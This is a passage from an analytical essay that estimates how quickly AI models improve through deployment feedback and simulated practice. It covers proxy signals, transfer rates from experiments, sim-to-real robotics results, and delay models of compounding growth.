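| Proxy cycle | Proxy loops that fit in a year | Safe run | Checks per year | Loops to count |
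|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 52 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| One week | 52 | 200 | 1 | 52 |
| Five hours | 1,752 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Five hours | 1,752 | 200 | 4 | 800 |

At Cursor's pace of one loop every five hours, a model would finish a safe run of 200 loops in six weeks and then have to wait for the next check against the slow outcome. With yearly checks, shortening the loop further would not increase the number of loops per year, but switching to quarterly checks would quadruple it. The slow outcome therefore limits the pace again, although each check now allows many loops instead of one.

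The safe run is the least reliable number in this calculation because loops differ in size, and a few large updates can exploit a proxy as thoroughly as many small ones. A developer would do better to limit the KL divergence from the last checked version and work out from its logs how many loops that allows. The developer also has to learn the limit from experience. Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that validating an early signal requires at least some long experiments, and that a signal that works for one kind of change may fail for another. Until the first annual results arrive, the developer can use an intermediate check, such as quarterly revenue or a more expensive judge. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the one they trained against, so they could run it only every 20 steps, which was often enough to show when the model's answers began to get worse.

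## Discounting simulated practice for what fails to transfer

A model can go through thousands of simulated loops while a company waits for one set of annual results. A forecaster should count that practice only for the improvement it brings to real work. The discount is the transfer entry in the estimate:

transfer = gain in real performance ÷ gain in simulated performance

If a million simulated steps raise a sales model's success rate by 40 percentage points with simulated customers and by 4 points with real ones, then 10% of the gain transfers.

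The discount should apply to the gain, but a forecaster can easily apply it to the steps by mistake. Gains usually shrink as training goes on, so suppose that each doubling of the steps adds two points. A million steps are about 20 doublings, which gives the 40 points. A forecaster who counts only a tenth of the steps still gets almost 17 doublings and 33 points, about eight times the real gain.

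A model can score lower on real work than in simulation even when all of its improvement transfers. If training raises its score from 50% to 70% in simulation and from 30% to 50% on real work, it scores 20 points lower on real work both before and after training, but transfer is 100% because both scores rose by 20 points. The gap matters to anyone deciding whether to use the model, but it doesn't slow improvement.

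### Trained models and learning algorithms

People who argue about transfer often mean different things by it. They may mean that a trained model's skills help with a new kind of task, or that the same learning algorithm can train a model on the new task, even though that model starts with no skill there.

Better transfer reduces how much a model must learn from deployment, while a better learning algorithm increases how much it gains from each deployment. Suppose a sales model has to improve by 40 points to be useful, and simulated practice improves it by 50 points with simulated customers. At 20% transfer, 10 of those points carry over to real customers. If each real campaign adds five points, the other 30 take six campaigns, or 7.5 years at 0.8 campaigns a year. Raising transfer to 60% would leave only two campaigns, or 2.5 years. A learning algorithm that doubled the gain from each campaign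 would instead cut the six campaigns to three, or 3.75 years, without making each campaign shorter.

### Davidson's case for a better algorithm

Davidson is mainly interested in algorithms. His essay for Forethought makes roughly this argument:

1. A trained network transfers badly. One trained on chess cannot play Go.
2. A learning algorithm transfers well, unless it looks highly specialised to the domain it came from. AlphaZero's algorithm learned both games.
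3. AI researchers working inside a data centre could find an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does, or less.
4. They could develop it on some digital tasks and check that it also works on very different ones.
5. An algorithm that passed would very likely learn real jobs from a similarly small amount of data.

His other examples of broad algorithms are the Transformer and the human brain. Engineers developed the Transformer, a network design, for text and later used it for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped the brain for hunting on the savanna, without selecting for wider usefulness, and people now use it for string theory. Davidson thinks AI companies would do better than evolution because they could measure transfer and keep adjusting.

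These examples are better evidence that a learning algorithm can be broad than that AI will find one that needs little data. AlphaZero played millions of practice games to master each board game, and Transformers need far more text than any person reads. Only the brain is both broad and data-efficient, which shows that such an algorithm can exist but not how to find it. Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency. He expects more from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material it reads during a task, and from AI systems that turn a little real data into a lot of practice material.

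### Reed's case for real practice

Reed starts by observing that AI models outscore law graduates on the bar exam but lose at tic-tac-toe. He takes this unevenness as a sign that models get good at whatever their developers let them practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, where one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model.

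Reed also says that most work leaves no record a model could practise on. The internet is full of advice on how to run a company but has few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is his main exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

Davidson also thinks trained networks transfer badly, and he accepts that if RL keeps generalising poorly, automating AI research may require training data for most parts of the work. Because the two men agree on this, experiments on trained models can't settle their dispute, but a forecaster still needs those experiments to decide how much to discount simulated practice.

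Davidson and Reed also agree that missing records could be created, and disagree mostly about the time and cost. Davidson would have people record themselves at work. Reed agrees that an AI company could do this, or even build its own factories and film the workers, but he thinks it would be slow and expensive.

Market signals are a harder problem for Davidson. If customers' preferences form only when people buy, as Reed argues, even a perfect simulator couldn't supply them. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game for which he plans for weeks, but his plans fail about five minutes into play.

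This is a good argument for some real practice, but it doesn't establish how much is needed. Reed would presumably learn more from a few evenings of play than from another month of planning, and an algorithm that learned as quickly as a person would also need only a few real games. A sales model that learned this quickly might still need several year-long campaigns. The need for market signals therefore seems to set a minimum number of real loops, which could be small.

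### Can researchers judge an algorithm on digital tasks?

Reed's remaining objection, that nobody can compare learning algorithms without real problems to try them on, is aimed directly at Davidson's plan.

Google DeepMind has run something close to Davidson's test. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used a neural network as the learning rule for many agents, each in its own environment, and repeatedly adjusted the rule in whatever direction made the agents learn better. They developed one version on 57 Atari games, then used it to train new agents on two sets of games that weren't used to develop it. The rule worked on those games too, although their images and controls were very different. Adding more varied games to the development set made the rule stronger.

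Earlier attempts had gone less well. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that learned rules lost performance in unfamiliar environments. Choosing the development environments more carefully reduced this loss. The researchers' rule, developed only on simple grid worlds, significantly outperformed an earlier one on Atari games.

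A large development effort doesn't guarantee this kind of breadth. *Celo2* (2026) compares two learned optimisers, which decide how far to move each weight during training. The older one, VeLO, took 4,000 months of computing time on Google's AI chips to develop, yet it failed on models with more than 600 million parameters, a limit that tests on small models alone would not have revealed. Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to develop and worked on a language-model task a million times larger than any it had learned from.

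Ordinary RL algorithms are also harder to adapt to new kinds of tasks than the AlphaZero example implies. According to *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, moving one from video games to robots takes substantial effort, expertise and computing power, because engineers have to retune its settings. The paper offers its own algorithm, Dreamer, as a remedy.

The best support for Davidson comes from work on predicting missing values in tables. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* describes TabPFN, an algorithm that learned to do this from millions of synthetic datasets. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning. This shows that an algorithm trained on artificial data can learn well from small amounts of new data. But TabPFN only makes predictions,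 and every table includes correct answers to learn from, so it never has to act and then wait to find out what happened.

The evidence that algorithms can transfer is therefore fairly strong, at least among tasks with fast feedback. Davidson's checks on unfamiliar digital tasks would expose an algorithm that works only on chess-like games. They could miss a weakness that shows up only outside digital tasks, such as needing to get a score within minutes or to start again after a mistake. He would include a few real tasks in the checks, which should help. But if those tasks took a year to produce a result, each comparison of two algorithms would also take a year.

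### Practice in one domain, tests in another

Researchers can measure transfer by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, did this with five text-based environments: online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, a crafting game, household chores and a grid world. They trained two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, separately in each environment and tested each trained model in all five.

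In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model (122 billion parameters) on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web browsing. None of the tasks involved software engineering, so they used two programming tests, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2, to check for transfer to very different work. Toolathlon, a test of general tool use, was much closer to the training tasks and shared some of their tools.

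The table shows the gain on other tasks divided by the gain on new tasks of the kind the model had practised. For the two small models, the figures are averages over the five training environments.

| Practice | Test | Gain on practised kind (points) | Gain on test (points) | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text environment, 3B model | The other four | 50.7 | 3.3 | 7% |
| One text environment, 7B model | The other four | 41.5 | 3.4 | 8% |
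| Office tasks, 122B model | Terminal-Bench 2 | 17.5 | 2.8 | 16% |
| Office tasks, 122B model | SWE-Bench Pro | 17.5 | 5.8 | 33% |
| Office tasks, 122B model | Toolathlon | 17.5 | 9.6 | 55% |

The averages for the small models combine very different results. When the 7B model practised answering questions with a search engine, it gained 14.9 points at that task and 18.5 at shopping, because both reward precise searches. Practice in the grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list.

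Training transferred very well from easy to hard tasks within a single environment. After the 7B model trained only on easy shopping tasks, its score rose by 44.0 points on easy tasks and 60.1 points on hard ones. This suggests that a simulator can leave out the hardest cases without much loss, as long as the tools and rules stay the same.

The larger model's results look better, but they come from a single training run. The 17.5-point gain was also measured on only 40 tasks, of which the model solved four before training and 11 after. Before RL began, the model was trained on 3,000 successful attempts by another model, so some of the gain may come from imitation. Percentage-point gains are also hard to compare across tests. Measured in log-odds, which give more weight to a rise from 10% than to an equal rise from 45%, transfer to the two programming tests falls to 26% and 9%.

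Even so, the model's behaviour suggests that it learned more than how to use office software. On SWE-Bench Pro, it ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416. Checking one's work is useful in most jobs, and Mehta and colleagues did not reward it directly.

How well simulated practice transfers depends on the choice of tasks, and realism is a poor guide to choosing them. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Meta in one of four environments at a time. Practice on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than practice in a simulated household did. The environments that transferred best required the model to sort through a lot of information and make long plans. Adding irrelevant details to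 the descriptions it read also improved transfer.

Mathematics also seems to be useful practice. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the minimum accuracy a trained model should reach in other domains. RL on mathematics raised that minimum in every other domain tested, by up to 25.9 points, whereas training on database queries lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), however, RL on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and code almost as much as RL on mathematics did. One explanation is that a short period of RL mostly brings out abilities the model already had, in which case many kinds of practice would work.

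Transfer can also change during training. In early experiments by Liu and colleagues, scores on unfamiliar environments fell while scores on the practised one kept rising. A forecaster who measured transfer after the first hundred steps and assumed it would hold for the next ten thousand could be wrong about whether performance on unfamiliar environments will rise or fall.

Based on these results, a reasonable starting guess is that 10% to 30% of the improvement from simulated practice transfers to work that shares tools and habits with the practice tasks, and less than 10% transfers to unrelated work. These estimates are rough, and all of the experiments measured transfer from one constructed test to another.

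### Code that passes the tests

In software, a constructed test can be compared directly with a real standard. Reed's figure on rejected code comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, grades code with automated tests, not the AI graders Reed mentions.

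METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 changes written by AI and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the AI approval rates by 0.68. A model with a raw rate of 34% would therefore score 50%. The adjusted approval rates were still about 24 points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. They rejected some changes for poor style, and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

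The 24 points are a gap in level, but transfer depends on how fast the two scores rose. The maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. If the test scores rose by 30 points a year, an invented figure, transfer would be 68%, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 104%. METR calls the evidence for the slower rise weak. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

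METR also warns against reading the gap as a fixed limit on ability. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a rejected change. Better instructions might have resolved many of the complaints. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that some tests reject valid solutions because they were written to check for one particular fix. METR checked a small sample of 27 problems for this and found it in one.

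Reed uses the gap to illustrate what would happen to an AI that improved itself against benchmarks alone. The gap does show that forecasters shouldn't equate test scores with finished work. But it offers little support for the stronger claim that real performance stops improving while test scores rise, because the maintainers' scores also rose.

### From simulators to the physical world

Robotics has the clearest measurements, because engineers can run the same trained model in a simulator and on a physical machine. Transfer has become surprisingly good. *MILER* (2026) describes a driving model trained with RL on more than two million simulated episodes, which took 68 hours on one chip. At a minute per episode, a real car would have needed almost four years. The developers then tested the model in two different vehicles, and each attempted three laps of a 3 km track without human intervention.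 One stopped during its last lap because it was too cautious about obstacles.

*FetchMan* (2026) reports a 73.3% success rate for a humanoid robot trained by imitation and RL, in simulation alone, to walk to an object and pick it up. Swapping the part of the model that processes images cut the success rate from 67% to 42% in simulation, and to zero on the real robot.

Simulated data can even work better than real data. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), a robot arm learned by imitating 1.7 million demonstrations that scripted planners had generated in simulation. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real trials of picking up objects and putting them down, while a leading rival trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data succeeded in 39.2%. The simulated data covered far more variety than anyone could practically record. A robot trained the same way did worse with doors, opening one in only two of nine trials,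 though hardware faults contributed to the failures.

Even when a system transfers well overall, the simulator can understate how much a design choice matters. *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) trained a robot arm in simulation to take over a retractor, the tool that holds an incision open, from a surgeon's hand. The full system, which used camera images with everything except the instrument blanked out, grasped the retractor in 94% of simulated trials and 90% of real trials on a model abdomen. Without this masking, the success rate fell to 88% in simulation but to 22% in reality.

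Across the eight versions the team compared, the correlation between simulated and real success was only about 0.3, or 0.6 without the unmasked version. A developer who relied on the simulator would also have chosen the wrong version, which grasped the tool slightly more often than the best one in simulation but slightly less often in reality.

Here too, the estimate depends on which outcome is measured. Teaching the robot to recover from mistakes raised its grasp rate by 14 points in simulation and 12 in reality, a transfer of 86%. But the surgeon also needs the incision to stay open as before, and on that measure the same training raised real success from 34% to 78%. A forecaster who looked only at the grasp rate would have undervalued the training.

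*SO-101 Bench* (2026) found a steadier relationship between simulated and real performance. Every robot model it tested did better in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 points, but comparisons between models carried over. Part of the gap arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so robots knocked it out of place. These models differed more from one another than the eight versions of the surgical robot did, which may explain why their rankings held up better. Large differences between models in a simulator are probably safe to act on, but small ones need a real test.

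### The observations that would separate the two views

In April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan tried to agree on what evidence would show that real-world learning is less of a limit than Narayanan believes. Narayanan said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world ability purely or mostly in a lab. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

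The driving and robot results since then partly meet this test, and they count against any general claim that simulation can't teach real skills. But Narayanan also distinguishes tasks by how serious errors are, and small trials can't show that a system is safe. The two vehicles in the driving experiment covered at most 18 km. Even if neither had stopped, that distance would be too short to rule out, with 95% confidence, an average of one failure every 6 km. A surgeon also couldn't rely on a robot that either misses the retractor or disturbs the incision in 22% of attempts.

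Developers of a robot simulator can use known physics, and they can weigh the plastic bin and correct the mistake. Nobody has equations for what a couple will regret about their wedding or what a client has left out when a lawyer drafts a legal complaint. The office and programming experiments are closer to this kind of work, but their graders check files and code rather than whether a client was satisfied. The case for simulation is therefore still weakest on whether practice transfers to work that depends on other people.

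They also discussed signs outside the laboratory. Narayanan said he would be very convinced if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. His view would also shift a lot if a general assistant that could send emails and book flights without special preparation arrived in 2025 or 2026, or if there were evidence that AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams, handle procurement and move significant sums of money.

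Such signs would show that AI had become more capable or more trusted, but not how it had learned. A reliable assistant might have learned from simulated practice or from millions of corrections by users, and companies such as Cursor now train on that kind of feedback. Cotra pointed out that outsiders can't test transfer properly without knowing what a model trained on, which AI companies don't disclose. A developer could determine whether simulated practice transfers to a particular job by keeping all real examples of that job out of training, then measuring how much the model improved at it as its simulated scores rose.

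## Turning a count of loops into a growth rate

After counting the loops and discounting practice that doesn't transfer, a forecaster still needs to know how much each loop improves real performance. If every loop brings the same percentage gain,

yearly growth factor = (1 + gain per loop)^(loops per year)

If each of Composer's 1,752 possible loops a year improved performance by 1%, performance would rise about 37-million-fold. Four loops that each improved performance by 10% would raise it by 46%. To match that, Composer would need a gain of only 0.022% per loop.

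### Gains that developers have reported

Cursor has published results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5, one version of its coding model. Jackson and colleagues found that training on real use made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%. The researchers don't state how many loops produced these gains, and the implied growth rate depends almost entirely on that number.

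| Time behind the 2.28% gain | Loops at five hours each | Gain per loop | Growth at the same pace for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours | 1 | 2.28% | About 10^17-fold |
| One week | 34 | 0.067% | 3.2-fold |
| Three months | 438 | 0.005% | 9% |

The first row is absurd. The second is impossible if more than 31% of edits were already staying in the code, because the share can't exceed 100%. A forecaster also shouldn't credit all of a product's progress to its loops with users. Cursor attributes the later improvement in Composer 2.5 to more training, harder simulated environments and new learning methods.

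Tencent's code-completion tool has a longer record. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes training the tool on the code that users eventually kept after correcting or replacing its suggestions. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, a 39% increase. Compounding that increase gives an acceptance rate of 57% after one year and 124% after two. Percentage growth is therefore the wrong way to extrapolate a success rate, which can't exceed 100%. Extrapolating the odds (acceptances divided by rejections) avoids this problem because odds have no upper limit. If the odds kept growing at the same rate, acceptance would reach 52% after one year and 77% after two.

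The gain also depends on which outcome is measured. While acceptance rose by 39%, the share of all code that came from the model rose by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The results from the five months don't isolate the gain from each loop, because the engineers were also improving how they extracted and filtered the data.

Many experiments can add up to a small improvement. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on A/B testing, describes a team of several hundred people at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that tests thousands of changes a year and aims to improve one measure of search quality by 2% annually. If the team met that goal by testing 2,000 changes, an invented figure, each would contribute an average of 0.001%. These wouldn't be 2,000 loops in a row, because many of the tests run at the same time and most ideas fail. Bing's advertising team,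 which also ships many small improvements, has increased revenue by 15% to 25% a year.

Averages can hide rare, large gains. One change to the way Bing displayed ad headlines raised revenue by 12%, but a simple change with that much effect occurs only once every few years. Chance can also produce apparent gains. If 2,000 changes had no effect at all, about 50 would still appear significantly beneficial at the usual 5% threshold. Bing therefore repeats the test of each successful change and counts only the gain measured in the repeat. A developer that adds up the apparent gains from hundreds of model updates needs a similar check.

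### What determines the gain per loop

Feedback can contain much more than a score. If a customer turns down a sales model's offer and writes "You should have asked the head nurse, who controls the budget", the model could learn what to do next time. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses such messages much as Cursor uses its hints, by training the model towards the answer it would have given if it had already seen the user's reply.

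Patel describes the same idea for longer work in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. After a long session on a task, one copy of the model teaches a fresh copy, which learns from the difference between the two copies' predictions for every token. The method needs no outside reward, but the teacher must have learned the right lesson during the session.

Current models are also sample-inefficient, meaning they need far more examples than a person to learn a skill. Patel puts their efficiency during training at about a millionth of a human's, though this is a rough figure. This inefficiency explains why live training has mostly taught a model the same thing from millions of users. One customer's sessions might be enough to train a new employee but too few to improve a model's weights. Davidson, in his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, says it is unclear how much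 the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved.

Extra computation can partly make up for this. Patel gives the example of EfficientZero, a game-playing program that runs dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one. He says it would probably beat a person at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. A sales model could similarly practice on imagined customers, but customers are much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

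Models are also poor at judging their own work, especially after being trained to satisfy their own judgement. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured this effect with a very small model, of 0.6 billion parameters, that shopped in a simulated store. The model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The table shows its average score out of 100 on separate tasks.

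| Judge | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| No training | – | 14 |

Both trained versions had completed the same number of nightly updates. Kongsilp then ran the experiment for a year. The version graded on the true outcome scored 64 by day 14 and 61 on day 365, so the last 351 updates did not raise the score. Another version, which graded itself after receiving the user's reaction, peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended the year at 5.

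Across 97 two-week runs, final scores tended to be lower when failed attempts made up a larger share of the accepted lessons (rank correlation −0.81). But correct lessons weren't enough. A separate model that read users' reactions more cautiously kept four of five runs at 53 to 60 on day 14. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22 because they had too few lessons, although the lessons were still mostly correct. Kongsilp leaves open whether a larger model would judge itself better.

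The same experiment shows why gains stop when a model runs out of things to learn. The model bought something in 19% of tasks before training and, with the true outcome as judge, in 99% by day 14. The quality of its purchases barely changed, going from 67 points out of 100 to 63. Almost all the progress came from learning to complete a purchase, which left little more to gain once the model did so in nearly every task.

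### Constant, shrinking and growing gains

Suppose the first loop improves performance by 10%. If every later loop does the same, performance rises about 14,000-fold after 100 loops. If the second loop's percentage gain is half the first's, the third's is a third of the first's, and so on, performance rises by only 67% after 100 loops and 110% after 1,000. The two cases look similar over the first few loops, so early results are a weak guide to long-run growth.

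*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), for example, reports two rounds of learning from simulated users, in which the second round used feedback on the updated model's own answers. Every method tested improved in both rounds. That is encouraging, but two rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would compound steadily or soon disappear.

For learning to compound, a better model must make the next loop more productive, for example by attracting more use. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that the best model will win more users and more complicated work, learn from the feedback and pull further ahead. This benefit shrinks as the developer's existing supply of data grows. By the batch-size relation described earlier, a developer at the critical batch size gets half the largest possible gain from each step, and 10% more data would raise its gain per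 step by about 5%. At ten times the critical size, the same increase would raise it by only 0.8%. A leading company with plenty of traffic would therefore gain little from extra users, unless they brought new kinds of work.

Better models may also produce better experience. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a cycle in which the developer deploys an updated model, extracts lessons from its new attempts and trains on them. According to the paper, better attempts should yield richer lessons. This could happen if a sales model that used to lose customers at the first email starts to reach negotiations. But on a fixed set of tasks, pass-or-fail feedback becomes less informative as the success rate rises above 50%, so the model has to keep moving to harder tasks for the feedback to stay useful.

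The remaining route is to learn more from each case, for example through a better learning algorithm. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion rely on this route. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the gains from AI doing its own research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Each doubling of capability would then take less time than the last. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, any number of doublings would fit into 30 months, although progress would reach some physical limit first.

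### How delay slows compounding

A simple model shows what a wait for feedback does to growth. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data from a real system. Let A(t) be the AI's capability at time t, and suppose

dA/dt = g·A(t − τ)

Here τ is the delay, and g is the growth rate the system would have without it. The model improves today by learning from what an earlier version did τ years ago, and a more capable version would have produced more useful experience.

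To find the long-run growth rate r, substitute A = e^(rt). This gives

r = g·e^(−rτ), or rτ·e^(rτ) = gτ

so growth settles at

r = W(gτ)/τ

where W is the Lambert function: W(x) is the number w for which w·e^w = x. The table compares a slow learner with a fast one.

| Delay | r when g = 2 a year | Doubling time | r when g = 10 a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 4.2 months | 10.0 | 0.8 months |
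| Five hours | 2.0 | 4.2 months | 9.9 | 0.8 months |
| Three months | 1.4 | 5.9 months | 3.8 | 2.2 months |
| One year | 0.85 | 9.8 months | 1.7 | 4.8 months |

A one-year delay makes the slow learner's doubling time 2.3 times as long and the fast learner's 5.7 times as long. This increase is the ratio of g to r, which equals e^(rτ), the factor by which the AI improves during the wait. A fast learner improves more during the wait, so its data come from a version that is much further behind. With a five-hour delay, even the fast learner is only 0.6% better than the version that produced its data.

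With a long delay, better learning also brings a smaller return. If τ is one year, raising g from 10 to 100 only doubles r, from 1.7 to 3.4. Once gτ exceeds about 2.7, cutting the delay by a given percentage helps more than raising g by the same percentage.

Companies can also create delay by holding a model back. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February but released it to the public only in June, and that a company would lose four months of learning from deployment in such a gap. In the equation, a four-month delay would lengthen the slow learner's doubling time from 4.2 months to 6.4. Holding a model back has this effect only to the extent that the company's models learn from public use.

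All of this assumes that improvements compound. If each lesson added the same fixed amount whichever version had collected it, a one-year delay would only postpone progress by a year. Delay does the most damage when improvements compound, which fast-takeoff forecasts also assume.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies a related delay, the time needed to train each new generation of AI. In its median case, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the developer must use one doubling to shorten training. In a very fast case, retraining raises the number from one to two, so it again slows the fastest scenario most.

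Its spreadsheet model gives larger and more uniform slowdowns. When the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long, whether it would otherwise have taken 8 months or 1.3 months. When the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes 2 to 2.5 times as long. Progress still accelerates in every case because better algorithms also shorten the effective training time.

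Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If a data problem made each take 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months, and each step would still be a quarter shorter than the last. Davidson expects most data bottlenecks to behave this way. But better algorithms can't shorten some waits, such as a customer's financial year. If each step also required a fixed 12-month wait for results, the steps would take 24, 21 and 18.75 months, and no step could ever take less than a year.

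### A worked estimate for one job

As a complete example, we can estimate how much the sales model's revenue per customer rises in the first year under deployment learning and under simulated RL. The inputs are invented, except for the transfer figure, which comes from the low end of the earlier range.

For deployment, the developer again trains on booked meetings every week, with a safe run of 20 loops and a revenue check that takes a year, so 20 loops count. The gain from each is

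gain per loop = full gain × B / (B + critical batch size) × ρ

The full gain is the improvement from one loop with unlimited data and revenue as the reward, assumed here to be 6%. If the number of customer results per loop, B, and the critical batch size are both 10,000, the developer gets half the full gain, or 3%. Using meetings as the reward instead of revenue halves the gain again, to 1.5%, because the correlation ρ between the two is 0.5. Twenty loops of 1.5% compound to raise revenue per customer by 35%.

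If the developer waited for annual revenue instead, each loop would use 520,000 results and gain 5.9%, but only 0.8 loops would fit into a year, so the yearly gain would be about 5%. Taking eight training steps from each batch would raise the yearly gain to 44% if every step produced as large a gain as the first. That is an upper limit because the later steps would use stale data.

In simulation, a round takes 90 minutes, so 5,840 rounds fit into a year. Suppose again that returns shrink, with each doubling of the number of rounds adding 20% of the starting revenue per simulated customer. Going from one round to 5,840 takes 12.5 doublings, a gain of 250%. If 10% of that gain transfers, revenue from real customers rises by 25%. The estimate needs no separate correction for proxy quality, because transfer already covers the difference between simulated and real customers.

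The next table halves and doubles each input while holding the others fixed.

| Input | Starting value | Yearly gain if halved | Yearly gain if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deployment (35%)** | | | |
| Proxy cycle time | 1 week | 35% | 35% |
| Safe run | 20 loops | 16% | 81% |
| Wait for the revenue check | 1 year | 81% | 16% |
| Results per loop | 10,000 | 22% | 49% |
| Correlation between meetings and revenue | 0.5 | 16% | 81% |
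| Full gain per loop | 6% | 16% | 81% |
| **Simulation (25%)** | | | |
| Cycle time | 90 minutes | 27% | 23% |
| Gain per doubling of rounds | 20% | 13% | 50% |
| Transfer | 10% | 13% | 50% |

Cycle time is the easiest input to measure, but it has almost no effect on either answer. In deployment, the check against revenue already limits the number of useful loops. With the same number of customers, releasing twice a week would even cut the yearly gain to 22%, because each loop would have half the data. Releasing every two weeks would raise the gain to 49%, as long as the safe run still lasted 20 loops.

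Halving the wait for the revenue check has a larger effect here than it would in the delay equation at such slow growth, because the developer has to stop and wait after 20 loops, and a shorter wait allows more loops. In the equation, learning continues during the wait and only the data get older.

Some inputs are more uncertain than others, which doubling every input ignores. A developer can measure cycle time to the minute. The experiments described earlier found average transfer rates from 7% to 55%, which would put the simulated gain between 18% and 138%. The gain per loop is even more uncertain. Cursor's 2.28% could have come from one loop or from all the loops in a quarter, and the gain per loop differs between those cases by a factor of more than 400. If the sales model's full gain were 0.06% instead of 6%, deployment would add only 0.3% a year. The gain per loop affects the answer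 most, and the published results do little to narrow its range.

The estimate also assumes that the model can already attempt every part of the job. If it has to discover several stages of a sale one after another, deployment complexity sets a minimum number of rounds, which an average gain per loop would not show.

Beyond the first year, how the gains change over time matters more than any of these inputs. If every deployment loop keeps adding 1.5%, revenue per customer will be 4.4 times its starting level after five years. If the gain per loop halves each year, revenue per customer will never exceed about 1.8 times its starting level. Gains from simulation slow even sooner under the assumptions used here. A second year of practice doubles the total number of rounds, which adds only two points to the first year's 25%. Another 25 points would take 5,840 times as much practice, unless the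 developer built better environments or found a better way to learn from them.

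## Why the published estimates disagree

Comparing the forecasts by cycle time, number of loops, parallel copies, proxies, transfer and conclusion explains much of their disagreement. Some forecasters measure learning in bits of information, others in weight updates, years of recorded work or the speed of AI research. None of the best-known forecasts gives a figure for the gain per loop, the input that mattered most in the worked estimate, and few give a number of loops.

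### Feedback delay as a training cost

The oldest of these models treats a slow result as an expensive one. In 2020, while at Open Philanthropy, Cotra wrote a draft report on how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One of her inputs was the effective horizon length: the amount of experience a model has to process, on average, before its developer can tell whether a small change to the model has helped. She measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is as much experience as a person takes in during a second. Roughly,

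training computation = computation per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of training examples

A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback about once a second, so its horizon is about one second. If a sales model got feedback only after a full year of revenue, its horizon would be 31.5 million seconds, and training it on the same number of examples would take 31.5 million times as much computation. Cotra allowed for horizons from one second to about 32 years and gave the most weight to those between 17 minutes and 12 days.

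Early signals such as booked meetings can shorten the effective horizon of a year-long campaign to weeks. The horizon therefore depends on both the feedback delay and the quality of the early signals, but it does not measure calendar time. A developer with enough computing power can process a million seconds of simulated experience in parallel, so a long horizon makes training more expensive but not necessarily slower. With real campaigns, the developer would still have to wait a year for each batch of results.

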